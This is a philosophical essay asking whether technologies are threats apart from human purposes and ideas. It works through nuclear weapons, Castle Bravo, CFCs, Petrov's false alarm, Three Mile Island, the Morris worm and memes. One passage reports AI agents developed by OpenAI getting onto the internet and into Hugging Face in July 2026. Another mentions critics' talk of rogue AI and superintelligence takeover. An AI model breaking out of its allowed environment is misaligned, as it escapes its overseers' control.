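Publishing the design of a real nuclear bomb would change little, because nearly everyone who wants the design can already work it out. If a nuclear bomb could be made from glass, metal and a battery, publishing the method would multiply attacks by a thousand. Knowledge is the main threat when it is the scarce thing an attacker needs, and a lesser threat when something else is scarce. The claim that dangerous knowledge is the real threat is therefore true of the hypothetical bomb but mostly false of the weapons that exist.

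Engineered viruses probably lie between these cases, and experts disagree about where. Nielsen wrote in early 2026 that bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. He also reported that biologists were sharply divided over whether AI models would soon be able to design organisms to order, and that some thought the idea was overblown.

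The number of groups that want to destroy a city is a thousand throughout the table. Halving that number by changing people's minds would halve every figure in the last column, but Bostrom argues that persuasion would help much less against the very worst inventions. Suppose an invention will bring civilization down if enough people are willing to use it, and nobody knows whether "enough" means one person or a million, with each factor of ten in between equally likely. If a million people are willing, civilization falls. If persuasion cuts their number to 500,000, civilization survives only if the threshold lies between 500,000 and a million. That range covers about 0.3 of the six factors of ten, so converting half of the would-be destroyers lowers the risk by about 5 per cent.

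## The argument that only people's purposes are dangerous

Bostrom assumes in his calculation that somebody has to be willing to cause the harm. A popular view is that this willingness is the only danger. American opponents of gun control say that guns don't kill people, people do, and many people who build other kinds of technology think of their work the same way. On this view, a list of the world's threats should include intentions but not technologies.

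Some people who hold this view blame shared beliefs and institutions more than individual users. The difference matters in cases like a nuclear false alarm, which is hard to explain by anyone's purpose but fairly easy by a doctrine.

### Pitt's case for neutral technology

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the slogan its most careful defense in a 2014 paper, "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Pitt's thesis is that made objects such as knives and bridges do not have values or contain them. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, rejects the thesis but sets out the argument for it clearly:

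1. If an object embodies values in any non-trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically, from the object.
2. People cannot do this.
3. Objects therefore embody no values at all, or embody them only in a trivial sense.

The first premise draws on pragmatism, a school of philosophy that dismisses any distinction that makes no difference to people's lives. Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates someone to act. A bridge can't endorse anything, so anyone who says it contains a value has to explain how a person could find the value there and be motivated by it.

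To support the second premise, Pitt imagines the blueprint of a highway overpass and asks his opponents to point to the value in it. They can point to the number for the clearance above the road, but the sheet has many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks any of them as a moral judgment. Values are no easier to find in a finished structure. At Virginia Tech, the university president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see a step towards a professional career and the students see everything that is good about the university. These differences make it hard to tell whose value the stadium contains, if it contains one.

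Pitt uses the word "trivial" to answer the obvious reply that designers have values and act on them. He agrees that they do. Suppose an engineer has to choose between a proven way of casting a concrete ceiling and a much cheaper one. How sure she needs to be that the cheaper ceiling will hold depends on how she weighs lives against money. But every human decision involves this kind of weighing, so in Pitt's view her choice shows only that people have values, which we already knew.

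Even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that a bomb has no values. That doesn't make the bomb harmless, since an avalanche has no values either and can still kill people. To support the slogan, Pitt needs the further premise that a thing without values does serious harm only when somebody's purpose directs it. Gun deaths in the United States mostly fit this premise. Unintentional shootings kill about 500 people a year there, roughly one in a hundred of all gun deaths, and nearly all the others involve someone who meant to shoot. Aum Shinrikyo's use of sarin fits too. The premise is harder to defend when a device does damage that no one wanted.

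### Institutions that lag behind machines

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who suffered lasting injuries in the First World War, thought that a failure of ideas had caused the war. In *Manhood of Humanity*, Korzybski (1921) argues that science and technology grow like the series 2, 4, 8, 16, because inventions lead to more inventions. Ethics, law, economics and government, he argues, grow only like 2, 4, 6, 8, or at best like a series that multiplies much more slowly. By the tenth term, the doubling series reaches 1,024, while 2, 4, 6, 8 reaches only 20.

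Societies need the two kinds of progress to keep pace with each other. When institutions lag, strain builds until they catch up in a violent "jump", either a revolution or a war. Because the gap keeps widening, Korzybski expected the jumps to become more frequent and more destructive. He blamed the lag mainly on the mistaken belief that humans are animals, or animals with something supernatural added. People had always held this belief and built their institutions on it. His remedy was "Human Engineering", a science of human welfare with the rigor of mathematics. After Hiroshima he applied the theory to the atomic bomb. According to the biography *Korzybski* (2015), he wrote in 1945 that control over atomic chain reactions would lead to disaster unless beneficial "social chain reactions" developed alongside it.

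Korzybski never says what a unit of ethical progress would be, so the two series illustrate his claim without supporting it. The Second World War fits the prediction well, but technical power has grown enormously in the eight decades since without another war on that scale. Believers in deterrence would attribute this partly to nuclear weapons, and the theory can't account for a weapon that prevents a jump.

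Korzybski's theory also makes a poor case against counting technologies as threats. It attributes the danger to a gap between technology and ethics, so both contribute to it. Backward institutions could not have produced the slaughter of 1914 with spears. In theory, Korzybski could have closed the gap by slowing technological progress. He chose to speed up ethics because he admired engineers and thought invention was good. That is a reasonable preference about remedies, but it doesn't show that the danger comes from ethics alone.

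Present-day critics of the AI industry object instead that fear of the machine distracts from the people behind it. Nathan Schneider, in *Technology as "an all-purpose agent of change"*, quotes the historian Leo Marx: "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." Schneider doesn't dismiss the possibility that AI could threaten human survival, but he worries that people who imagine a rogue AI killing everyone with a bioweapon stop thinking about the politics of arms races and lose the habit of governing themselves. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) likewise calls "human versus machine" debates misplaced because they obscure questions of power. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes a similar view to Meredith Whittaker, who heads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, the author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Both argue that talk of an imminent takeover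 by superintelligence distracts from a concentration of economic and computing power that already exists.

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, develop this into a theory of "decoys", by analogy with magicians' misdirection. In what they call the safety decoy, AI companies describe their product as a possible danger to humanity and themselves as best placed to manage it. Critics then argue about technical safeguards while the companies keep acquiring data centers, capital and influence over governments. Vertesi and colleagues argue that even debating what AI really is serves the companies, because the vagueness of the term lets them sell it to everybody.

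In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) apply the complaint to an event in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI had developed got onto the internet and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to examine datasets there. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that talk of "rogue" and "autonomous" agents made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable quirks of behavior, when familiar rules on cybersecurity and product safety would have covered them.

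Luccioni and LaCroix may well be right about the security failures, but a lapse by the company and an act by the agents can both be causes of the same intrusion. If a zookeeper leaves a cage unlocked, the zoo is at fault, but the tiger is still dangerous. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. Luccioni and LaCroix name chief executives, chief scientists and investors as the main source of the alarm, though they also mention that some of the field's most revered researchers have issued such warnings and that thousands of people have signed open letters calling for a pause.

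Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether fear of an AI takeover crowds out other worries in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about readers, but weaker evidence about the critics' main concern, legislators, who have limited time and hear from lobbyists.

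The critics are still right that "AI" covers chatbots, credit-scoring formulas, data centers and imaginary superintelligences, and that a claim about one of these need not hold for the others. That is a reason to ask whether particular systems are dangerous. Whether the agents in the July incident were dangerous doesn't depend on how broadly people use the word "AI".

These critics' views don't fit easily with Pitt's either. Vertesi and colleagues stress that chips, buildings and supply chains make an arrangement of power last. If they are right, the hardware does something that its owners' beliefs could not do alone.

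### What a device makes easy, and what it demands

Comparing gun and knife attacks is a good way to test whether the same purpose is equally dangerous with any equipment. In 1968 the criminologist Franklin Zimring compared police records of both in Chicago and found that the gun attacks were about five times as likely to kill. Zimring thought that a stronger intent to kill among gun attackers explained little of the difference, because many of the knife attackers had stabbed their victims repeatedly or in vital places. If he was right, many of the deaths resulted from the choice of weapon.

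A gun may also affect what its owner wants. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, whom Miller quotes, says a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman and the other person into a potential victim, so the agency lies in the person and the gun together. Miller sympathizes with this view but doubts it will persuade anyone who hasn't felt this effect. He carried an M-16 for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, found the power intoxicating and came to believe he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Zimring's figures are better evidence, since they don't depend on how carrying a gun feels.

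The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" that devices can favor some social arrangements over others. His famous example is a set of low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches. Historians have disputed the story, partly because the parkways were closed to buses anyway.

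Another of Winner's examples is a tomato-harvesting machine that researchers at the University of California began developing in the late 1940s. It suited large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner didn't think anybody had plotted against small farmers.

His strongest case is the atom bomb. He argued that some technologies practically require a particular kind of politics, and that a society with atom bombs has to put them under a centralized, strictly hierarchical chain of command, whatever it thinks of hierarchy elsewhere. The states that now have nuclear weapons are as politically different as Britain and North Korea, but as far as outsiders know, all of them let only a small number of people decide whether to use the weapons.

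Pitt says that machines don't make anyone do anything, and his answer to Winner concentrates on the bridges. The prejudice was Moses's own and does not appear in the blueprint, which shows only a height. The effect of that height also depended on what other people did. If bus companies had responded by buying lower, cheaper buses, the bridges might have helped the people Moses wanted to keep out.

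Someone could extend this answer to the bomb. It is physically possible for a government to leave a warhead unguarded. The bomb requires a guarded chain of command only if people want to prevent its theft, so the requirement comes from their purpose. This is correct, and it weakens Winner's talk of requirements. But nearly every government shares that purpose, and none would set up such a chain of command to guard spades. The arrangement results from both the wish to prevent theft and the bomb's unusual properties, and it would change if either did.

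Under Miller's test, an object embodies a value if its function involves that value, it needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. Bars that divide a city bench into single seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, but they may also help an old man stand up, so the bench is a doubtful case. The furnaces of the Nazi death camps are a much clearer case. They had extra chambers for speed and did not keep one person's ashes apart from another's, and those features made sense only for disposing of murdered people in great numbers.

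Miller's most useful point for this question is that a decision built in concrete outlasts the person who made it and the opinions of the period. Pitt thinks it trivial that objects reflect their designers' decisions, but people can abandon a purpose long before anyone rebuilds the object that served it. If Winner's story is true, the overpasses kept blocking buses long after the movement against segregation had changed the law and many people's minds. Computers can preserve decisions in the same way. As late as 2016, the United States still used 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks to help run its nuclear arsenal. The people who programmed such machines have usually left, and their successors may no longer know why a given line of code is there.

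This applies the withdrawal test to a less violent example than the minefield. A defender of the neutrality thesis could still reply that there was a harmful purpose at the start.

### Harm that nobody meant

On 1 March 1954, American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in the Castle Bravo test. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses with the deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would be inert. But fusion also releases very fast neutrons, which can break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The bomb therefore made far more tritium than the designers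 expected, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

Radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls to the east and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September. American forces didn't evacuate the people of Rongelap, the worst-affected inhabited atoll, until about two days after the explosion.

The planners wanted a very large explosion and knew that it would produce fallout, so they had the general kind of harm in mind. But they did not expect the lithium-7 to behave as it did, or the explosion to be two and a half times as big as planned. The bomb passes the surprise test for that excess.

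The result of the withdrawal test depends on when the purpose is withdrawn. If Washington had given up its purpose the evening before the explosion, the bomb would have stayed in its building on the reef and hurt nobody. A minute after the explosion, giving it up would have had no effect on the ash. The danger of the device therefore depended on people's plans only until somebody fired it.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, did great damage to the ozone layer, though they were developed to make refrigerators safer and not for a military purpose. Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride, which were poisonous and sometimes leaked into people's homes. Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, led the search for a safer replacement. In 1930 he filled his lungs with the new gas and blew out a candle in front of the American Chemical Society to show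 that it was neither toxic nor flammable.

CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. A free chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone and soon passes it on to another loose oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

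The chlorine comes out of the reaction unchanged and can react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, more than forty years after Midgley's candle demonstration. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

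CFCs easily pass the surprise test, at least until 1974, when scientists warned that they could damage the ozone layer. The view that blames people's purposes is more plausible for companies that kept selling CFCs after that. CFCs also pass the withdrawal test, because the harm continues after production stops. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict production and later ended nearly all of it. But CFC-12, a common refrigerant, stays in the atmosphere for about a hundred years on average. If emissions stopped completely, the fraction left after *t* years would be roughly e^(−*t*/100), so about half of the gas would remain after 69 years. In 2022, scientists advising the United Nations expected the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 state in about 2066, decades after nearly all production ended.

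The third case did no harm. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reasoned that the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing, so he reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that a satellite had registered sunlight on high clouds as the flame of rocket engines.

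Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows how close the false alarm came to causing a war. But it raised the chance of one on a night when neither government intended to attack. This is difficult for anyone who holds that only purposes are dangerous, because neither government could have removed the danger by giving up an intention it did not have.

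The doctrine version fits this case much better. Both sides believed in deterrence and had planned to fire back quickly, possibly before the incoming missiles landed. Without those plans, the signal would have been a routine fault for a technician to investigate. The satellite was a threat only in combination with the doctrine, so by the strict withdrawal test it was not a separate threat. The alarm still passes the surprise test, because the designers had not expected that particular reflection.

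### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that accidents of this kind were a regular product of certain systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he described two features that make a system prone to them. The first is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways that operators can't see or don't expect. The second is tight coupling, where one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely disrupts the others. A nuclear power plant has both features. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because he thought them inevitable over a long enough period, however rare.

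Perrow's main example was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out. The operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but it meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water drained out through the valve. Misleading readings led the operators to think there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

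None of these faults was remarkable by itself, but ordinary faults can combine in a great many ways. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but no design team can examine them all. Adding safety devices helps less than one would hope, because each one, like the relief valve and the Soviet satellite, is another part that can fail or mislead.

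Perrow's critics think he made such accidents sound more mysterious than they are. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors saw the danger and wrote a memo about it, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Someone had the necessary idea, but it didn't reach the people who needed it, which counts in favor of those who blame institutions.

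### Accidents as failures of thought

The best reply for a defender of the ideas view is that accidental harms also come from missing or mistaken ideas, since better ideas would have prevented them. Nobody at Bikini meant to poison a fisherman, but the designers held a false belief about lithium-7. Midgley did not understand the stratosphere, and the operators at Three Mile Island had not received a memo they needed. Korzybski stated the principle in 1921, when he wrote that engineers know "that wrong methods are alone responsible for disastrous results".

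The reply replaces the claim that only purposes are dangerous with a broader one, since a false belief about lithium is not a purpose. Castle Bravo is a test of the broader claim because the belief and the lithium can be varied separately. If the designers had known the truth about lithium-7 but fired the same device on the same morning, it would still have yielded 15 megatons. They would probably have cleared a larger area and moved the islanders beforehand, so fewer people would have suffered. If they had still believed that lithium-7 was inert, and it really was, the yield would have been about 6 megatons, as they expected. The false belief explains why nobody was ready, but it added nothing to the explosion, which was larger because the lithium supplied tritium.

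A defender might object that better-informed designers would have used less fuel or a different mixture. That is quite possible, and it shows that knowledge can make people safer. But the lack of a remedy is not the source of the harm. For example, mosquitoes gave people malaria even though people once blamed it on bad air, and so shut their windows at night and ignored stagnant water.

Missing ideas are an even weaker candidate for the source of the danger. An idea is something people hold, and in 1930 nobody had any ideas about chlorine in the stratosphere. If a gap in human understanding counts as an idea, then the danger of every earthquake and shipwreck also lies in ideas, since somebody who knew enough could have been elsewhere. The claim that danger lies in ideas would then be true of every danger, and we could learn nothing about technology from it.

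The defender can still blame the decision to build such things at all. Perrow would have agreed up to a point. He thought societies should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because no improvement in design or training would make them safe enough, and he saw the underlying issue as the power of a few people to impose risks on many others. Responsibility may well lie with the people who make these decisions. But Perrow's case against the decision depends on what the reactors and weapons can do even when everyone involved is trying to prevent an accident.

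## Three senses in which a technology is called autonomous

People who call a technology autonomous can mean at least three things. Some mean that technical development as a whole follows a course nobody steers, because societies keep adapting to it. Others mean that a particular device or program copies itself and spreads without its maker, and still others mean that a machine selects its own actions. People don't call a technology autonomous merely because its operators lose control of it, as they did with the reactor during the accident at Three Mile Island.

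Writers often shift between these meanings. The political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the idea "that somehow machines will develop a volition of their own". Winner (1977) mentions this in *Autonomous Technology* as an obvious objection to his approach. But many of the writers Winner discusses worried about technological development as a whole, which could be out of control even if no machine had volition.

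### Development that nobody steers

The best-known version of that worry comes from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, is about what he calls "technique". By this he means every method that people have arrived at by reason and made as efficient as their stage of development allows. Technique includes machines, but also police work, office administration and the selection of jet pilots.

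Ellul argues that technique has become independent of the people who use it. New methods are expensive and the problems they address are urgent, so people apply them before anyone can work out the effects. DDT was widely used as an insecticide because it was thought to be harmless to warm-blooded animals. By 1951, DDT dissolved in fat was known to poison them, and Ellul reports rickets in calves that had drunk contaminated milk. When a method does harm, the usual remedy is another method. In Brazil, planters cleared forest to grow sugar cane, and rain then carried off the topsoil. Ellul thought people would give up that way of farming only if some new technical advance led them to.

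People also adapt themselves to what machines can do. Ellul cites the historian Siegfried Giedion's study of the mechanization of baking. Dough is full of living yeast and doesn't suit machinery, so the industry tried to change the bread, and mechanization succeeded only because customers' tastes changed too. Winner calls it "reverse adaptation" when people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. Ellul compares a human being to a slug, or fake coin, in a slot machine, because the slug starts the machine but has no part in what happens next.

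Winner finds the idea of autonomous technology "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and asks why so many level-headed people have believed it. He traces the word to Immanuel Kant, who held that a will is autonomous if it follows laws it gives itself. The outside law that ought to govern technology is presumably human will, so calling technology autonomous implies that human will no longer governs it.

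The physicist Werner Heisenberg, whom Winner quotes, suggested how this could happen without any mysterious force. Nations that combined science with engineering became dominant, so nations with no inclination to combine them had to do so too.

The obvious objection is that people and institutions still choose. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men". Like the critics of the AI industry, he thought that blaming the machine drew attention away from the people in charge of it. Winner concedes that this makes a good deal of sense. He also reports that Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, used the idea of runaway technology to partly excuse the crimes of the Nazi regime. The belief that technology is out of control can do harm even if it is false. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of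 Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that when influential people believe that technology drives history, their belief has real consequences.

There is also plenty of evidence that governments can refuse a technology. They restricted CFCs, and Germany closed its last three nuclear power stations in April 2023 although they still worked. Ellul's answer to such cases is that a state that intervenes for sentimental or theoretical reasons will achieve nothing or make matters worse, and if it intervenes for reasons of political technique, then one technique is merely acting on another. The German decision is hard to fit into the first category, since the reactors are shut. Ellul could put it in the second, but then almost any successful policy counts as technique, and it is hard to see what would count as evidence against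 him.

A weaker version of the claim survives the objection. Suppose a town has twenty bakers and one buys a machine that makes a softer, cheaper loaf. The others can each buy a machine or lose their customers. Everyone makes a choice, but nobody chooses that the town will eat only soft bread in thirty years. The same is true of an arms race in which every government would prefer that nobody built the weapon. These outcomes aren't inevitable, since a town council or a treaty could change them, but the necessary collective action may never happen. Because the bakers have no top decision-makers, Melman's advice to identify them doesn't help much in this case.

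The modest version is plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave together. If everyone stopped inventing, investing and buying tomorrow, technical development would stop too, though the machines already built would still be there. Development as a whole therefore clearly fails the withdrawal test. Ellul may help explain why dangerous technologies get built against most people's wishes, but he gives no reason to think that a technology, once built, is a danger apart from the people who keep using it.

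### A program that spreads without its maker

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that could break into one computer after another and copy itself onto each. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor computer network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and attract no attention.

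In *The Internet Worm Incident*, written before Morris had made any public statement, Spafford (1991) warned against guessing Morris's motives from the code. Spafford noted that the program contained nothing that would deliberately damage a computer, but also nothing to stop it from spreading.

Morris gave the worm four ways to break into a computer. Two exploited errors in common programs, one that handled email and one that supplied information about a computer's users. The third took advantage of computers that accepted commands from other "trusted" computers without a password. The fourth was guessing passwords, starting with obvious ones such as the user's name spelled backwards and then trying a built-in list of 432 words. Some sites reported that guessing broke more than half of their passwords.

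Morris knew that several copies of the worm on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it, so he had each new copy check whether the computer already had the worm. But a system administrator who learned about the check could defend a computer by having it falsely report that a copy was there. To get around this, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. The Second Circuit describes this as every seventh "yes", but according to Spafford, the code made this a random one-in-seven chance. Most new copies looked for another copy on the same computer, and if they found one, one of the two would eventually shut down. The one copy in seven that skipped this check became, in Spafford's word, "immortal".

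One in seven sounds cautious, but what matters is how often it applies. Suppose that every vulnerable computer already has one copy, and that each copy breaks into other infected computers *a* times an hour. A seventh of those break-ins leave a permanent extra copy, and each extra copy then makes break-ins of its own. The average number of copies per computer after *t* hours is therefore

c(t) = e^(at/7).

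If *a* is 2, an invented but modest figure, the average computer has about 31 copies after twelve hours. If the ratio were one in seven thousand, it would still have about one copy.

Morris's second safeguard was that shutting a computer down killed the worm, and people typically did that every week or two. In the same simple model, weekly shutdowns remove copies at a rate of 1/168 per hour, so copies pile up whenever a/7 is greater than 1/168, which means each copy makes more than one such break-in a day. The real worm was far more active. One computer in the University of Chicago physics department logged over 225 attempts from Cornell in a single night.

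The formula can't hold for long, because an overloaded computer slows down every copy on it. It also leaves out mistakes in the check. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989), two members of the MIT team that took the program apart, found that the check often failed when several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other or when the computer was already busy. Even a copy that was due to quit tried the obvious passwords first. Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload, while Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on these other flaws. Either way, a busy computer made the check less reliable and so became busier.

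Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at MIT to disguise where it came from. By around midnight, the load on a computer at the University of Utah was climbing toward ten times its normal level, and at Princeton the main computer crashed. When Morris realized what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 in the morning with instructions for stopping the worm. The network was so clogged, partly by administrators shutting down their mail systems, that the warning took more than a day to get through.

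The number of computers the worm affected is less certain than most accounts suggest. The usual figure is 6,000, and GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a review for Congress, says "up to 6,000". According to Eichin and Rochlis, the figure arose after MIT staff told a television crew that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that perhaps a tenth of MIT's own were infected, which they admitted was a guess. Reporters then applied the tenth to the whole internet. Spafford put the share at under 5 per cent, which would be fewer than 3,000. Experts cleared the worm from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, but dealing with it cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000.

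The worm passes the withdrawal test more convincingly than most weapons do. Within hours, Morris had given up his purpose and was trying to stop it, but it kept spreading. Monitors were still recording infection attempts in early December. The result of the surprise test is mixed, as it was for Castle Bravo. Morris knew that extra copies could crash a computer, so he wrote the check, but he badly misjudged how many there would be. The worm fails the decision test because it tried its list of targets in random order, so no one, including the worm, chose Princeton.

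### A machine that selects its own actions

A chess program differs from the worm in almost every relevant way. It stays on one computer and makes no copies of itself. Its programmers give it the rules, the aim of winning and some method for judging positions, but nobody chooses its moves in advance. It selects each move by comparing it with others. The programmers may not understand a move, and the program may well beat them.

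When people say that a machine selects its own actions, they roughly mean that it chooses a step by comparing possible steps against a goal, and that no person has specified the step. There are many borderline cases. Ellul was impressed that by 1952 an automatic pilot could take off and land certain supersonic aircraft. That pilot continually corrected its course, but it was closer to a thermostat than to a chess program because engineers had worked out beforehand how it should respond to each error.

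The three kinds of autonomy are independent, so each has to be shown separately. The chess program selects actions but does not spread, while the influenza virus spreads without selecting anything. Either could exist in a society that firmly controls its technical development.

### Ideas that get away from their authors

People who think a technology such as AI differs in kind from the ideas behind it often point to its autonomy. The main difficulty is that ideas also surprise their authors, spread without their help and change as they spread.

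The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1960s, in work collected in *Objective Knowledge* (1972), that the products of thought can surprise the people who make them. He placed these products, such as theories, problems and arguments, in a third world, distinct from the physical world and the world of individual minds. People make them, but they then have properties that nobody put there. His favorite example was the counting numbers. Popper thought that people invented them, perhaps to keep track of animals, but nobody decided which numbers would be odd or even, or that 7 would be prime, meaning that only 1 and 7 divide it exactly.

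Some facts about primes are far from obvious. Euclid proved, for example, that there is no largest one. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. With 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the result is 30,031, which is 59 times 509, and both of those are primes missing from the list. The first people to count sheep weren't thinking about any of this, but it already followed from the way they counted.

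Many mathematicians believe that numbers were discovered, not invented. If they are right, the consequences of numbers depend even less on human intentions, so their view doesn't support the claim that ideas contain only what people put into them. Dangerous ideas also have consequences that nobody put into them. Strategists adopted deterrence to prevent a war, and later found that the doctrine could reward a state for shooting first in a crisis if it expected the other side to shoot anyway.

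In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that evolution needs only a replicator, something that gets copied with occasional changes, where some versions get copied more than others. Genes are one kind of replicator. Dawkins proposed that tunes, catchphrases, fashions and beliefs are another, and he called them memes. A meme spreads because something about it makes people repeat it, whether or not it helps them, just as a cold virus spreads without helping anyone. A belief can therefore evolve into something that its originator would have hated.

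It is unclear where one meme stops and the next starts. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people mostly don't copy ideas but rebuild them from hints and what they already know. People also change ideas on purpose, whereas genetic mutations are undirected. These are serious problems for a science of memes, but the comparison with technology requires only that ideas spread beyond their authors' control and change as they spread, and the history of any religion shows that they do.

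The psychologist Susan Blackmore extended Dawkins's account to machines. In her view, genes were the first replicator on Earth. They eventually produced human brains, which could imitate, and imitation gave rise to a second replicator, memes. Humans then built machines that store and copy information much more accurately than brains do. Around 2008, Blackmore proposed that once machines copy, vary and select information, that information is a third replicator, which she named "temes". She accepted that people still did most of the varying and selecting at the time, but expected this to change.

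By that standard the Morris worm was barely a replicator. Computers copied it, but the copies were all alike, so it could not evolve by selection. Blackmore's proposal also makes it hard to draw a sharp line between ideas and technology, because it treats temes as the next step in a series that already includes ideas, with the same evolutionary process at work throughout.

The argument against a difference in kind can now be put briefly:

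1. A feature that ideas also have cannot make technology different in kind from ideas.
2. Ideas have consequences that nobody intended, spread without their authors, and evolve.
3. So a technology that surprises its makers, spreads or evolves is not, for that reason, different in kind from ideas.

The argument seems to me sound as far as it goes.

A likeness between technologies and ideas does not show that a technology can't be a separate threat. Two things can be of the same kind and still be separate, as twins are. However much the Morris worm resembled a rumor, it kept spreading after Morris had changed his mind.

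### Whether ideas need minds

Someone who distinguishes technologies from ideas can reply that an idea needs minds to act through, while a computer worm or a germ does not. A rumor has no effect while everyone in a village is asleep, but a germ can still spread among them.

Chain letters are a good test because they closely resemble worms. In the spring of 1935, a letter known as "Send-a-Dime" spread from Denver with a list of six names. Each recipient was supposed to mail a dime to the person at the top, cross that name off, add their own at the bottom and send copies to five friends. If nobody broke the chain, each person's name would reach the top of 15,625 letters (5^6) and bring in $1,562.50. The letters swamped the Denver post office, much as the worm swamped computers, though presumably nobody had wanted that.

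But someone read each of those letters, found it tempting and made copies. If all the recipients had lost faith in the scheme, they would have thrown away any letters that came later. The chain letter therefore fails the withdrawal test, so the reply is right about this case.

A Christmas greeting that spread by electronic mail in December 1987 is harder to classify. It was a small program written by a student in West Germany. When someone ran it, it displayed a Christmas tree and sent itself to every address it could find in that person's files. It clogged IBM's internal network. Each copy needed a person to start it, but that person only wanted to see the tree and did not intend to pass anything on. Spafford similarly distinguishes a worm, which can run independently, from a virus, which does nothing until someone runs the program it is attached to. Saying that a technology "needs a mind"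 can thus mean that someone has to accept an idea, or only that someone has to run a program.

The other test case is a stored program that never runs. After Eichin and Rochlis and their colleagues reconstructed the Morris worm's code, they had to decide whether to publish it. They were willing to explain how the worm worked, because writing a new one from an explanation takes considerable skill, but they withheld the code because someone could add a destructive line or two and release it again. GAO likewise concluded that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage.

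That code was as harmless as any other blueprint when it was in a drawer at MIT, but it had needed no one to operate it once it was running on a computer. The reply therefore holds only for running programs.

A running worm isn't self-sufficient either. It needs electricity, a network and computers with the right flaws, so perhaps worms depend on computers as ideas depend on minds. But stopping a worm is different from stopping an idea. A person can think an idea over and reject it, so people can stop a chain letter by persuading its readers. The mail program that let the worm in could not reject it until a programmer rewrote the program. Persuading Morris did not stop the worm either, and people had to repair or disconnect the machines.

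So the reply succeeds, but it does not show that self-copying programs are a new kind of threat, which its defenders need to show. Germs, landmines and falling rocks also act without a mind, so this property only distinguishes physical things in general from ideas. Self-copying is not new either, since microbes did it long before anyone had ideas.

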